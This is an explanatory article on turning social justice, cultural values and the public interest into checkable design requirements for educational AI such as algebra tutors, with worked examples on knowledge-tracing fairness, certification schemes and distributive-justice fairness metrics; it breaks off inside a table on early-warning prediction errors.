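# Social justice, cultural values and public interest as design criteria for AI in education

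## What do social justice, cultural values and the public interest mean for educational AI?

Educational AI is software that uses data-driven models to teach, score, predict, advise or allocate places in education. Some kinds are decades old, while the newest run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce text. Governments and researchers often ask that all of it serve social justice, respect cultural values and act in the public interest. These are values, meaning things that people think are worth promoting or respecting. They don't specify what a system must do, so nobody can check a system against them directly. Builders and buyers therefore need design criteria, which are checkable requirements that follow from a value. For an algebra app, one criterion might be that the poorest fifth of a class finishes the course as often as everyone else, though people disagree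 about whether justice requires this.

### What the software decides

An adaptive tutor picks the next exercise for each student. Many tutors rely on knowledge tracing, which predicts from past answers whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The tutor then makes a small decision, repeated many times, about whether the student should keep practising a skill or move on to the next one. Automated scoring gives an essay or short answer a mark, which can affect a student for years. Early-warning predictors estimate from records who is likely to fail or drop out, so that staff can step in. These estimates depend heavily on which records are used. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) cites earlier work in which the choice between institutional records and learning-platform data affected whether disadvantaged students'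 success was overestimated or underestimated.

Admissions and school-assignment algorithms rank applicants, or match families to available places using their order of preference. Giving a place to one child means denying it to another, whereas a tutor can in principle help every pupil, and this difference matters a good deal for justice.

LLMs have added conversational tutors and assistants for teachers to educational AI. Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from England, lets a teacher select a year group, subject and topic, then suggests a learning objective based on the National Curriculum and matching activities. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), which funds trials in English schools, had 464 primary teachers plan lessons with or without Aila. According to EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, the Aila group saved about 49 minutes a week, but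 their use of the tool fell over the ten-week trial, and fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully influenced their teaching.

It is unclear how much conversational tutors help students. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle schoolers and an AI assistant that hurt college students' engagement and grades. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) rates AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Meanwhile, EEF cites a survey in which two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning. EEF's own trials of guided AI for homework and revision will run in 2027.

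### Where values enter a mathematics tutor

A hypothetical AI tutor teaches algebra to thirteen-year-olds in a state school. Its parts are standard, and somebody has to decide on each of them before a child uses it.

The builders of educational AI have to choose which outcome to optimise. Most AI algorithms train toward a single objective, such as learning gains or scores on a final test, and Barnes, Danish and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Ethical and Just AI in Education Research*, warn that such an objective may miss much of a student's context and potential. Even builders who optimise for test scores must decide how to weigh different pupils' gains. An AI tutor tuned to raise the class average does best by helping whoever improves fastest, while one tuned to get every pupil above a minimum score puts most of its effort into the pupils at the bottom.

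Educational AI also needs data, and whole groups can be left out of that data by accident. Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024), in *The Ethics of AI in Education*, describe unLOCKE, a project to help primary pupils resist impulsive wrong answers in maths and science. Many of the schools, mainly rural ones, lacked equipment or reliable internet, so the researchers couldn't collect the range of interaction records they needed to make the software adapt. An algebra tutor built on data with similar gaps would presumably adapt best to children in well-connected towns.

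The language and examples a system uses are design choices too. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues note that many systems use mainstream British or American English and matching cultural references. They cite a 2013 finding that students whose main language was African American Vernacular English reasoned better about science when the software used that dialect.

The rule for when practice stops looks like pure engineering. Bayesian knowledge tracing, the commonest method, treats a skill as something a pupil either has or lacks, and keeps a running probability, $P(L)$, that the pupil has it. A pupil without the skill may guess right, with probability $P(G)$, and a pupil with it may slip, with probability $P(S)$. After a right answer the estimate becomes

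$$P(L \mid \text{right}) = \frac{P(L)\,(1-P(S))}{P(L)\,(1-P(S)) + (1-P(L))\,P(G)}$$

and the software then allows for the chance, $P(T)$, that a pupil who still lacked the skill picked it up from the exercise. Practice stops when the estimate passes a threshold, typically 0.95.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, fitted this model to a simulated class of about half fast and half slow learners. Fast learners had a 30% chance of picking up the skill from each exercise, and slow learners had a 5% chance. The model has to use one rate for everyone, and the fitted rate was about 10%. With the fitted parameters, four right answers in a row raise the estimated chance that a pupil has the skill from 7% to 30%, 66%, 89% and finally 97%, at which point the pupil moves on. This is too soon for slow learners, whose true parameters give only 84% after the same four answers,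 so they need a fifth exercise.

Doroudi and Brunskill simulated 5,000 slow learners and 5,000 fast learners using the tutor. 5.5% of the slow learners moved on without the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast learners. Giving every pupil the same amount of practice does much worse, because getting the gap that small would take around 46 surplus exercises per pupil, compared with about five with the tutor. Simulated pupils can show how the mechanism works, but not how big the gap is in a real school.

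The obvious remedy is a stricter rule, but it adds surplus practice. Doroudi and Brunskill also tested a cruder rule, which stops practice after a set number of right answers in a row. Raising that number from three to five cut the share of slow learners who moved on too early from 10.3% to 0.4%, but it also raised surplus practice from about four exercises per pupil to about ten, for fast and slow learners alike.

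Designers of an AI tutor must decide how much of quicker pupils' time to use so that slower pupils learn algebra. Doroudi and Brunskill count an outcome as equitable when different groups reach the same level of knowledge, however long it takes them, and acknowledge that this is a value judgement others may not share. Tschiatschek and colleagues amend this definition, calling a tutor equitable only if it teaches every skill to every student in the least possible time. Needless exercises then count as a harm in themselves, and they admit that no real tutor can fully meet this standard. A stricter rule for when pupils may move on makes a tutor fairer by the first definition but less fair, by the second, to the pupils it holds back.

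The last consideration is the contract. In April 2026 the British government offered £300,000 each to up to eight companies to develop AI tutors for 13- to 15-year-olds. Its press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, required every bidder to show how its product would benefit disadvantaged pupils, and ruled out training models on pupils' work without parental permission. Under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's contract notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the government will own the quality standard and share it with the market, while each supplier will own its prototype. Buying finished tutors for schools is a separate step. A school that buys its own products has less information to guide it. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports that in a government-funded pilot most firms'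 claims about their products proved "impossible to substantiate".

### What the three values mean

Social justice concerns how people share benefits, burdens and standing. Barnes and colleagues define it as a responsibility to distribute the first two equitably. For the tutor, the benefit is algebra learnt, and the burdens include needless drill. Philosophers disagree about which shares are just, so any measure of fairness is open to the same disagreement. Standing is harder to measure. A pupil may get her full share of algebra from software that marks her way of speaking as an error, but those who put recognition (having equal standing with others) at the centre of justice would still consider this unjust to her.

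Cultural values concern what a community considers good and how it teaches. They include language, faith, manners and stories, as well as whether children learn alone or together, and by arguing or by watching an elder. An ordinary AI tutor already reflects a choice of teaching method, because each child works alone at a screen.

The public interest concerns what someone could justify to everyone as members of the public, rather than to a supplier or a single group. Theorists disagree about what such a justification requires. Questions of public interest include whether a company may train its model on children's schoolwork and whether it may keep to itself a prototype that taxpayers helped fund.

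One rough way to distinguish social justice, cultural values and the public interest is to ask who could complain when an educational AI system fails on each. People who get less than others, or count for less, could complain of social injustice. A community could complain that a system disregards its cultural values even when every community fares the same, because an AI tutor could push aside all local ways of teaching equally. Anyone, including a taxpayer with no children, could complain that a system doesn't serve the public interest.

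### A case in which they conflict

Rori is an AI maths tutor that students in Ghana use through WhatsApp on basic phones. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) compared five schools where students used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week with six schools where they did not. Between February and August, the students using Rori gained 5.1 points on a 35-question test, while the others gained 2.1. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which is large for education, and the tutor cost about $5 per student a year.

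The result is promising but less certain than its reported significance suggests. The study randomly assigned whole schools, but its statistical test treats pupils as independent. The network that built Rori also ran the schools. About 30% of the Rori group missed the final test, compared with 20% of the comparison group, and those pupils had started with lower scores, which matters for any claim about the weakest pupils. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a much larger trial in more varied settings.

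Suppose a tutor as cheap and effective as this one works only in English, and a district where families speak Dagbani at home has to decide whether to adopt it. The English-only limit is hypothetical, but the worry is real. *Why AI can’t transform classrooms until it learns local languages*, a report from the international development news outlet Devex, covers Rori and similar pilots.

The case for the tutor is strong if we judge it by who gains. These children are poor, few of them would otherwise get any tutoring, and a fourteen-year-old who can't do fractions is at a disadvantage whatever language they speak. Their parents may well want them to learn in English, because examiners and employers use it. But using the tutor twice a week for years also teaches the children that serious thinking happens in English, and a community that values its own language has reason to mind that however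 high the scores go. The public interest could support either side, because a ministry can justify to everyone a cheap tutor that reaches everyone, and can also justify keeping the country's languages in its classrooms. A Dagbani version would resolve the conflict if it were free, but a ministry that pays for one may reach fewer children this year. A larger trial would measure the gain in maths, but the ministry would still have to weigh that gain against the community's interest in its language.

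### Why education is a special case

Much software raises these questions, but they are harder in schools, partly because the users are children, who can't give full consent for themselves, and partly because the users can't leave. An adult who dislikes a language app can delete it, but a thirteen-year-old has to use the tutor the school bought. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues expect the harms of biased educational AI to be profound and long-lasting because schooling is compulsory.

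Societies also expect schools to pass on values, so a designer can't escape the problem by leaving values out. Biesta (2008), in *Good education in an age of measurement*, distinguishes three purposes of education. Qualification gives people knowledge and skills. Socialisation brings them into existing social, cultural and political orders. Subjectification helps them become independent of those orders. All three apply even to mathematics. Pupils learn algebra, which is all the tutor's stopping rule tracks. They also learn that mathematics matters from its place in the timetable and the exams, and they may learn to use mathematical reasoning to question what everyone around them takes for granted.

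A defender of test scores could reasonably reply that number skills are useful for all three purposes, and that without some measurement nobody would notice that the slow learners were moving on too early. Biesta grants that measurement has let people argue from facts instead of assumptions. The complaint is that people then tend to value whatever they can easily measure.

Coelho, Ham and Jones, in *Understanding Biesta's three purposes of education*, find contradictions between the purposes and say that later writers often use them loosely. Postmodern critics go further and argue that educating children for rational autonomy is itself a form of socialisation into modern Western culture. If they are right, a tutor that trains children to question tradition imposes a culture just as much as one that trains them to follow it. Biesta replies that subjectification remains distinct from socialisation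 if it rests on each person's uniqueness in responding to others rather than on rational autonomy. It is hard to see how anyone would test whether a tutor supports subjectification in this sense.

Labaree (1997), in *Public Goods, Private Goods*, sorts American disputes over the goals of schooling by who holds each goal. Citizens want schools to prepare equals for self-government, taxpayers and employers want capable workers, and families want their own child to get ahead. The first two goals treat education as a public good, which benefits even households with no child in school, as Labaree (2025) points out in *What Schools Can’t Do*. The third treats it as a private good, worth most to those who have more of it than their rivals. If every pupil in England got the algebra tutor, as British ministers hope, employers would get more numerate recruits, while a family that had been paying for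 private lessons would lose some of the advantage it paid for. Whether that loss is a harm or the aim of the policy depends on which goal one starts from, and Labaree doubts that research can settle the choice: "Goal setting is a political, and not a technical, problem."

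## How does a value become a requirement that a system can pass or fail?

Suppose ministers have agreed that the algebra tutor must be just, respect its pupils' cultures and serve the public. Several methods can turn these values into requirements that a buyer can check before paying. All of them involve choices that the values don't settle, so much of their usefulness comes from making people write those choices down.

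### Finding the values

The best-known method is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing at the University of Washington in the late 1980s. Designers go back and forth between three kinds of investigation as the design changes. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and where those values might clash. In empirical investigations, they interview, survey or observe the people affected. In technical investigations, they examine how existing technology helps or hinders a value and what new features could support it.

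Friedman and colleagues also distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but feel its effects. The algebra tutor's direct stakeholders are pupils and teachers. Its indirect stakeholders include parents, private tutors who lose customers, and a pupil at another school who wants the same college place. Ordinary user testing would miss all of these indirect stakeholders.

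One of the method's tools, value dams and flows, can turn opinions into design decisions. Designers first remove any feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes (a dam), then favour the remaining features that many people like (a flow). If most of a class enjoys a public leaderboard but the three pupils who always come last dread it, designers would remove the leaderboard, even though a simple vote would have kept it. But the same rule would let a few angry parents remove an Urdu version of the tutor that a quarter of the school wanted.

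### Getting from a value to a number

Designers can learn from interviews that pupils and parents care about privacy, but not what the software should do about it. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) divides the remaining work into two tasks, conceptualising the value and specifying it. Conceptualising a value means saying what it is, largely independently of any particular product. Specifying it means turning it into norms and design requirements for a particular context.

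Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need to be able to decide who sees what and change their minds later. On a third conception, privacy means information flows only where the norms of its setting allow, as when patients tell a doctor things they wouldn't tell an employer. The designers have to establish those norms and build them in. Algebra tutors built on these conceptions would differ just as much. A tutor built for secrecy might delete its record of each pupil's mistakes after the lesson, and so adapt badly from week to week. One built on the third conception could keep those records for years, provided only the pupil's teachers saw them.

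Van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 as a way to make values specific. It has values at the top, norms for the particular context in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. Delft Design for Values (2018) includes one of his examples, the design of housing for chickens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that hens should have enough room. A design requirement comes from European law, under which an enriched cage must give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, an area that an inspector can measure.

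Designers can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what purpose each requirement serves. This is useful for examining an existing tutor, such as one that stops practice once it estimates a 95% chance that the pupil has the skill. The threshold is presumably there so that pupils neither waste time nor move on too early, which in turn serves learning. Fairness between quick and slow pupils may not have been considered, so anyone who wants the threshold to serve fairness has to argue for that separately.

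Moving down the hierarchy from value to requirement is harder, because the idea of welfare alone does not explain why the requirement is 750 square centimetres rather than 700 or 900. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, makes the same point about autonomy. One of its norms is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one of its requirements is to always show the different options available, but it says the relationship between the layers "is not deductive". A system could show every option and still steer people by the order in which it shows them. Van de Poel asks whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the norms together are enough, and both are matters of judgement.

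IEEE 7000 sets out this work as a documented procedure. The engineering association IEEE published the standard in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it the next year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. An organisation that follows the standard first describes how its system will work, who has a stake in it, and how much control the organisation has over outside partners. An organisation that builds a tutor on another company's LLM may have little control over that company.

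Next, the organisation elicits values through several sets of questions about benefits and harms, effects on people's character, duties, and the ethical traditions of the place where people will use the system. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, found that different ethical theories bring out different perspectives on a technology, which is a reason to use more than one. For example, a question about benefits would probably lead people to mention the algebra pupils learn, but they might not consider whether pupils who get a hint at every pause learn to give up sooner until they are asked about character.

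The organisation then groups the answers into clusters, ranks the clusters and derives "ethical value requirements" from them. These can be technical or organisational, such as a rule about who reviews complaints. The organisation turns them into system requirements by analysing risks, in more detail for high-risk systems. Each requirement is traceable to a value, so an engineer who wants to drop one to save money can see what it was for. But the organisation chooses the ranking and the thresholds itself, so two companies could both follow the procedure faithfully and sell tutors that treat slow learners very differently.

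### The three values, worked through

Here is one possible hierarchy for the algebra tutor, in a school where 150 thirteen-year-olds use it and a quarter of them speak Urdu at home. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Social justice | Cultural values | Public interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Pupils who start behind should master each skill as reliably as the others before moving on | The tutor should treat a pupil's home language as a proper language for mathematics | The public should be able to replace what it pays for |
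| Requirement | The tutor must not send the lowest-scoring fifth on without a skill more often than it does the rest | A pupil can answer in Urdu or English and get the same mark for the same reasoning | The school can move its pupils' learning records to a rival tutor |
| Measure | Failure rates of the two groups on a paper test one week after moving on | Marks for 200 pairs of answers that bilingual teachers have matched in meaning | Share of one class's records that a rival can load, and the time this takes |
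| Threshold | The lowest fifth's rate is at most 5 percentage points higher | Marks agree in at least 190 pairs | At least 99% within ten school days |

An inspector could take this table into a school and come out with a verdict. Each step down has lost something, though.

The norm in the first column reduces justice to whether pupils learn the skills. It leaves out needless drill, how the tutor speaks to pupils, and the children in other schools who have no tutor. The requirement then defines "behind" by entry score, so a poor child with a middling score no longer counts as behind. It also only compares the two groups, so a tutor passes even if it sends 40% of each group on without the skill. To prevent this, the buyer would have to add a maximum rate for everyone. The measure has a different problem, because a paper test with wordy questions partly measures reading.

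In a single school, a result measured against the threshold is mostly noise, because the lowest fifth is only 30 pupils and each one moves the group's failure rate by 3.3 points. Even if a tutor sent on exactly 10% of each group without the skill, chance alone would produce a gap above 5 points in nearly one school in five. Pooling twenty schools would make such a false result very rare, but the average could then hide a single school where the tutor really does fail its weakest pupils.

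The first step in the second column reduces culture to language, which leaves out whether children learn by arguing or listening, alone or together. The requirement covers marking but not teaching, so the tutor could explain everything in English through English examples and still pass. Comparing marks also can't show whether any pupil dares to use Urdu in front of classmates. And the ten disagreements that the threshold allows may not be random. If all ten involve the everyday Urdu that pupils speak at home rather than textbook Urdu, the tutor passes even though it doesn't serve the pupils the norm was about.

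The third column leaves out most of what people argue about under the heading of public interest, including whether the tutor is worth its price and whether the supplier may train models on pupils' work. Being able to leave a supplier is a fairly small part of that value. It is in the table because it is easy to test, which is a poor reason to include it and probably a common one. Even if the system passes the test, a rival supplier might load every record and be unable to interpret half of them.

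The requirements in different columns can also conflict. The justice check needs named entry scores and test results, which anyone who understands privacy as secrecy would want to delete. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each value, redefine a value so that the conflict disappears, or invent a design that avoids it. The table sets minimums, so a tutor with an excellent record on justice still fails if its marks agree in only 189 of the 200 pairs. A common scale would let good algebra results make up for lost Urdu answers, but somebody would have to decide how much algebra makes up for each lost answer.

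### Does the measure capture the value?

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach (2021) apply ideas about measurement from the social sciences to these problems. Socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness are constructs, meaning abstract properties that people infer from something observable. Operationalisation is the choice of what to observe and how to infer the construct from it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalisation.

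A good measure needs reliability, which means giving similar results when someone repeats it, and construct validity, which means capturing the thing it is supposed to capture. The justice threshold in a single school fails on reliability. Validity takes more work to check, and Jacobs and Wallach break it into several questions, which one can put to the tutor's paper test:

- Does it look plausible at all? (face validity)
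- Does it cover the whole of the skill, or only the kind of equation that is quick to mark? (content validity)
- Do its results agree with other evidence, such as a teacher's judgement after talking to the pupil? (convergent validity)
- Does it track something it shouldn't, such as reading speed? (discriminant validity)
- Do the scores predict what they ought to, such as how pupils do in the next unit, and do they support other hypotheses that people already have reason to believe? (predictive and hypothesis validity)
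- What happens once people use it? If suppliers know the test, they may tune the tutor to its questions. (consequential validity)

These questions can catch large errors. A supplier might propose using the tutor's own estimate of mastery as the measure, since it costs nothing and exists for every pupil. That measure would show no gap between fast and slow learners, because no pupil moves on until the estimate passes 95%. But in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, the estimate was too high for slow learners, so the measure could miss a real gap.

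Other disagreements survive any amount of checking. Imagine two teams that both test whether Doroudi and Brunskill's simulated tutor is "equitable". The first team measures how many slow learners move on without the skill and allows 5%. The second counts needless exercises and allows six per pupil. If the tutor stops practice after three right answers in a row, the first team fails it and the second passes it. If it waits for five, both verdicts flip. Neither team has miscounted, and better data wouldn't bring them together. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, and they would say that these teams disagree about what equity is while appearing to disagree about a tutor. (The next section takes up the main formulas for fairness and the ideas of justice behind them.)

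ICEIE (2024) certifies educational technology, and its equity criteria include a design that can be adapted to at least two different groups of learners. Digital Promise's *Centering Students' Diverse Lived Experiences Certified Products* describes a badge for products that, among other things, work on a poor internet connection and are usable by native speakers of Spanish, Mandarin and one other language. A tutor could meet all of these particular criteria even if its makers had never checked their training data for racial bias. A school that sees "equity" or "diverse" on a badge has to read the criteria to learn which problem the makers worked on.

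### A certificate for racial equity

Digital Promise, an American education nonprofit, also offers a certification specifically about racial bias, Prioritizing Racial Equity in AI Design. Nidhi Hebbar and Madison Jacobs, who founded the Edtech Equity Project, developed it with Digital Promise because existing AI principles "felt too abstract to really hold the edtech market accountable" (Hebbar & Jacobs, 2021). They also warned that a product can be racially biased without collecting data on race, because racial bias already affects school records that look neutral.

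According to THE Journal's *Digital Promise Launches New Prioritizing Racial Equity in AI Design Product Certification* (2022), vendors must submit evidence that they are intentional and transparent about designing for equity, "critical, collaborative, and reflective" in improving the product, and accountable for equitable learning experiences and outcomes. It is hard to see how an assessor could fail a company for not being reflective enough. The application form is more concrete. GovTech's *Edtech Equity Project Tackles Racial Bias in AI Learning Tools* reports that it lists five qualifications, including at least two practices for reducing bias and a way to override the product's decisions for an individual learner, which assessors can check by trying it.

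These descriptions set no limit on how much worse the product may work for one racial group than for another. The certification mostly covers how a company operates. Its first holder, in October 2022, was SoapBox Labs, an Irish company whose software recognises children's speech. A natural test would compare how often the software mishears children from different groups. SoapBox Labs' announcement, *Digital Promise Equity Certification* (2022), claims that the technology "shows no racial bias" but gives no error rates. The company's chief executive told The Irish Times, in *SoapBox Labs awarded anti-bias AI certification* (2022), that the whole point of certification was an in-depth look at internal processes.

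There is a decent case for starting with process. Digital Promise's Sierra Noakes told Herold (2022), in *Why Schools Need to Talk About Racial Bias in AI-Powered Technologies*, that there was "tremendous resistance" from companies to collecting data and breaking it down by race. A certificate that required error rates by race might have had no applicants, whereas one that rewards companies for checking for racial bias could lead to the data that a stricter test needs. Madison Jacobs described the aim at the pilot's launch as "purpose—not perfection" (Digital Promise, 2021).

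Herold also asked why people who don't believe that schools are systemically racist should support the scheme. Jacobs replied that opposition to checking whether students get fair treatment is proof that racism exists, and that anyone who thinks there is no bias has nothing to lose from a check. Only the second argument is good, because if opposition counts as proof, nobody could show that the premise was wrong. A sceptic can accept an inspection without accepting its premise, provided that the inspection could come out either way, as an error-rate test could. An assessment of whether a company prioritises racial equity is less likely to persuade someone who doubts that it should.

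Few companies seem to have taken up the certification, even though applying was free during the pilot. Herold counted 61 products with Digital Promise's certificate for research-based design by April 2022, and 27 with its certificate for learner variability. No second holder of the racial equity certificate seems to have come forward publicly, and the text of Digital Promise's *Partner-Issued Certifications Certified Products* names none. Digital Promise's *Partner-Issued Certifications* still listed the racial equity certificate in late August 2026, with a one-sentence description.

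Digital Promise has focused on a broader certificate, Responsibly Designed AI, which it launched in April 2025. According to Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025), 39 district leaders, school staff, researchers and others helped design it, and districts including Chicago and Denver were preparing to use it in purchasing. SoapBox Labs has earned this certificate too.

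The requirements in Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* are much easier to fail. A company needs public documents on privacy and data security, labels on AI-generated content that users might mistake for a person's, and a way for users to report bias and to override at least one AI decision. It must also give two examples of bias that its own monitoring found, and say what it changed. This criterion is clever because a company that never looked for bias has nothing to submit, but two small fixes satisfy it however much bias is left. The list also no longer mentions race. The certificate expires after two years, which makes sense for software that changes every few weeks.

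Neither certificate covers whether a product teaches anything, so a tutor certified as fair may do little for students in any group. Digital Promise states that its certifications do not endorse products or their efficacy, and evidence of efficacy is scarce. The nonprofit EdReports looked at ten vendors that had added AI to their teaching materials and found third-party evidence of better outcomes from only one, as Apfel reports in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (2026).

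### Which values deserve weight, and who enforces them?

Some philosophers think the problem starts earlier, with the values a design begins from. In *What Values in Design?*, Manders-Huits (2011) objected that value sensitive design defines values as what people consider important in life, and so provides no basis for distinguishing moral values from mere preferences. Some parents may consider it important that the tutor keeps their child ahead of the neighbours' children. Designers who interview parents will record this alongside other parents' wish that nobody falls behind, but the method gives them no way to decide which should count for more. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren, in *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments*, concluded that designers must add an ethical theory. They recommended a mid-level one, more definite than a list of stakeholders' concerns but less sweeping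 than a complete moral philosophy.

Friedman and David Hendry answered in their 2019 book that the method by then included a commitment to at least three values: human well-being, justice and dignity. Van de Poel also wants designers and stakeholders to examine together whether there are good reasons for the stakeholders' values, rather than simply accept them. They may not need to agree on everything, because people with different moral views can settle on the same list of requirements, just as a socialist and an employer might both want every pupil to master fractions.

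A commitment to justice and dignity settles the easy cases, ruling out, for example, a wish to see some other group of children do badly. But it can't settle the dispute over surplus exercises, because both teams care about justice. Le Dantec and colleagues had criticised value sensitive design for roughly the opposite fault, arguing that designers who fix a list of values in advance will overlook the ones that people in a particular place hold. Van de Poel adds that negotiation tends to favour whoever has the most power. The later section on participatory design covers who should take part.

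In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that agreeing on principles does not ensure that developers follow them. Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which also rests on a few abstract principles. Mittelstadt argued that those principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them formal duties, and because the profession has long-established norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish a doctor who ignores them. AI developers have little of this. An engineer who loosens the tutor's stopping rule to make its completion figures look better breaks no professional oath to the pupils and has no professional licence that could be revoked.

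Methods like IEEE 7000 answer part of the objection by offering a way to put principles into practice. One could also reply that teachers already have professional duties to children. Requiring that a teacher can override the system keeps someone in charge who can be held to account. This works for a decision such as which maths set a child joins, but less well for an AI tutor that makes hundreds of small decisions in a lesson. The newer Digital Promise certificate requires an override for only one kind of decision or recommendation.

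Buyers may be a better substitute for a licensing body. Digital Promise (2024) offers districts a template for asking vendors which certificates they have earned, including any for racial equity. This is weaker than requiring the certificates, and no law makes American vendors disclose bias in their AI, according to the Edtech Equity Project, cited by GovTech. Some governments now set product standards, which a later section compares. Mittelstadt's proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk AI and making companies responsible rather than individual engineers.

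A school authority could get some of the same effect through an ordinary contract, by withholding payment from any supplier whose tutor exceeds the five-point limit on the gap between the weakest pupils and the rest. It would have to pool results from many schools before judging any supplier, because with only 150 pupils it would refuse to pay nearly one in five of the suppliers whose tutors were perfectly fair.

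## Which idea of justice does a fairness measure express?

A five-point limit on the gap between the weakest pupils and the rest concerns only the difference between the two groups. The school authority could instead have asked how well the weakest pupils do, regardless of the others, or whether every pupil reaches a minimum, and it might then have paid different suppliers. Each rule fits a different view of justice. But according to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021), researchers who build fairness statistics have drawn mostly on anti-discrimination law rather than philosophy, so the view behind a given statistic often goes unstated.

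### Who gains from a tutor

When a product helps two groups that start at different levels, the gap between them can close, stay the same or widen. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) say a product achieves equality of impact if both groups gain the same amount, and equity of impact if the group that starts behind gains more, so that the gap closes. Most of the studies they cite found that educational technology widened gaps.

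Suppose a ministry is choosing between three algebra tutors for two equal-sized groups of pupils, whose average test scores start at 50 and 70.

| | Lower group | Higher group | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Tutor X | 58 | 85 | 27 | 71.5 |
| Tutor Y | 56 | 72 | 16 | 64 |
| Tutor Z | 55 | 75 | 20 | 65 |

Y is the best tutor by equity of impact, because only Y narrows the gap, while Z is the best by equality of impact, because both groups gain five points. Yet both groups end up with higher scores with X than with Y or Z.

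Equality and equity of impact are both egalitarian ideas. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, write the egalitarian condition as

$$E(U \mid J=j, A=0) = E(U \mid J=j, A=1)$$

where $U$ is the benefit people get, $A$ is their group, and $J$ sorts them by how strong a claim they have to the benefit. Among people with equal claims, the average benefit should be the same in both groups. If the benefit is the gain in score, Z meets the condition. If it is the final score, none of the tutors does, and Y comes closest. So the two ideas differ about what to equalise.

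The usual objection to egalitarianism is that it can favour levelling down, meaning a more equal result that leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. Choosing Y over X would do this, leaving the lower group 2 points worse off and the higher group 13. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) cites G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin as holding that equality best describes what justice is, before any compromise with other values, even when it means levelling down. On that view, a minister could consider Y the more just tutor but still buy X for the sake of other values.

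Y has a stronger defence in schools, which depends on what the scores are for. If a selective college gives its places to the highest scorers, the lower group will probably win fewer places under X (58 against 85) than under Y (56 against 72), even though it scores two points higher under X. If what matters is being able to do fractions, the objection stands and X is better. Most school subjects serve both purposes, which is partly why people who agree on all the numbers still disagree about gaps.

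Other theories of justice don't aim at equality. John Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities as long as they do as much as possible for the least advantaged. Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society rather than for software, but Baumann and others adapt it into a rule called maximin, which chooses the option that gives the worst-off group the most. Here that is X, with 58. Prioritarians count everyone's benefits but give extra weight to those who have least. Baumann and others express this as maximising $k$ times the worse-off group's benefit plus the better-off group's, with $k$ greater than 1. X scores highest for any such $k$, because both groups benefit most under it.

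A fourth tutor, W, shows where these views differ. It brings the lower group to 60 and the higher group only to 71. Maximin ranks W above X, but X has the higher overall average, 71.5 against 65.5. A prioritarian compares $60k + 71$ with $58k + 85$ and prefers W only if $k$ is above 7, meaning that a point for the lower group counts more than seven times as much as a point for the higher group. People who say they give priority to the disadvantaged rarely name a value for $k$, but a choice between W and X would show whether it is above 7.

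Sufficientarians hold that what matters is whether people have enough. If enough means 60 points, only tutor W is acceptable. If it means 55, all four are, and the gaps above that line don't matter. The choice of threshold therefore decides which tutors are acceptable, and somebody has to defend it. The idea is also harder to apply to groups, because a group that averages 60 could have half its members below 60. Kuppler and colleagues state the principle for individuals, which is closer to what most sufficientarians care about.

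Under Amartya Sen's capability approach, the scores alone can't rank the tutors. Sen argued that people differ in what they can do and be with the same resources. A pupil who scores 58 and lives near a sixth-form college has options that a pupil with the same score and no college within reach lacks. Baumann and colleagues suggest that a fairness test could reflect this by giving the same outcome a different value for each group. Working out those values well would mean following pupils after they stop using the tutor.

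### Who gets flagged

Many educational AI systems make predictions that affect people. The standard checks on these systems are group fairness measures, which compare outputs or errors between groups. For example, an early-warning tool might flag students who are likely to drop out in two groups of 1,000, where students in group B drop out twice as often as those in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
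|---|---|---|
| Students who drop out | 100 | 200 |
| Students flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged students who drop out | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged students who stay | 60 | 120 |
| Share of all students flagged | 12% | 24% |
| Share of dropouts flagged (true-positive rate, TPR) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are right (positive predictive value, PPV) | 50% | 50% |
| Share of stayers wrongly flagged (false-positive rate, FPR) | 6.7% | 15% |

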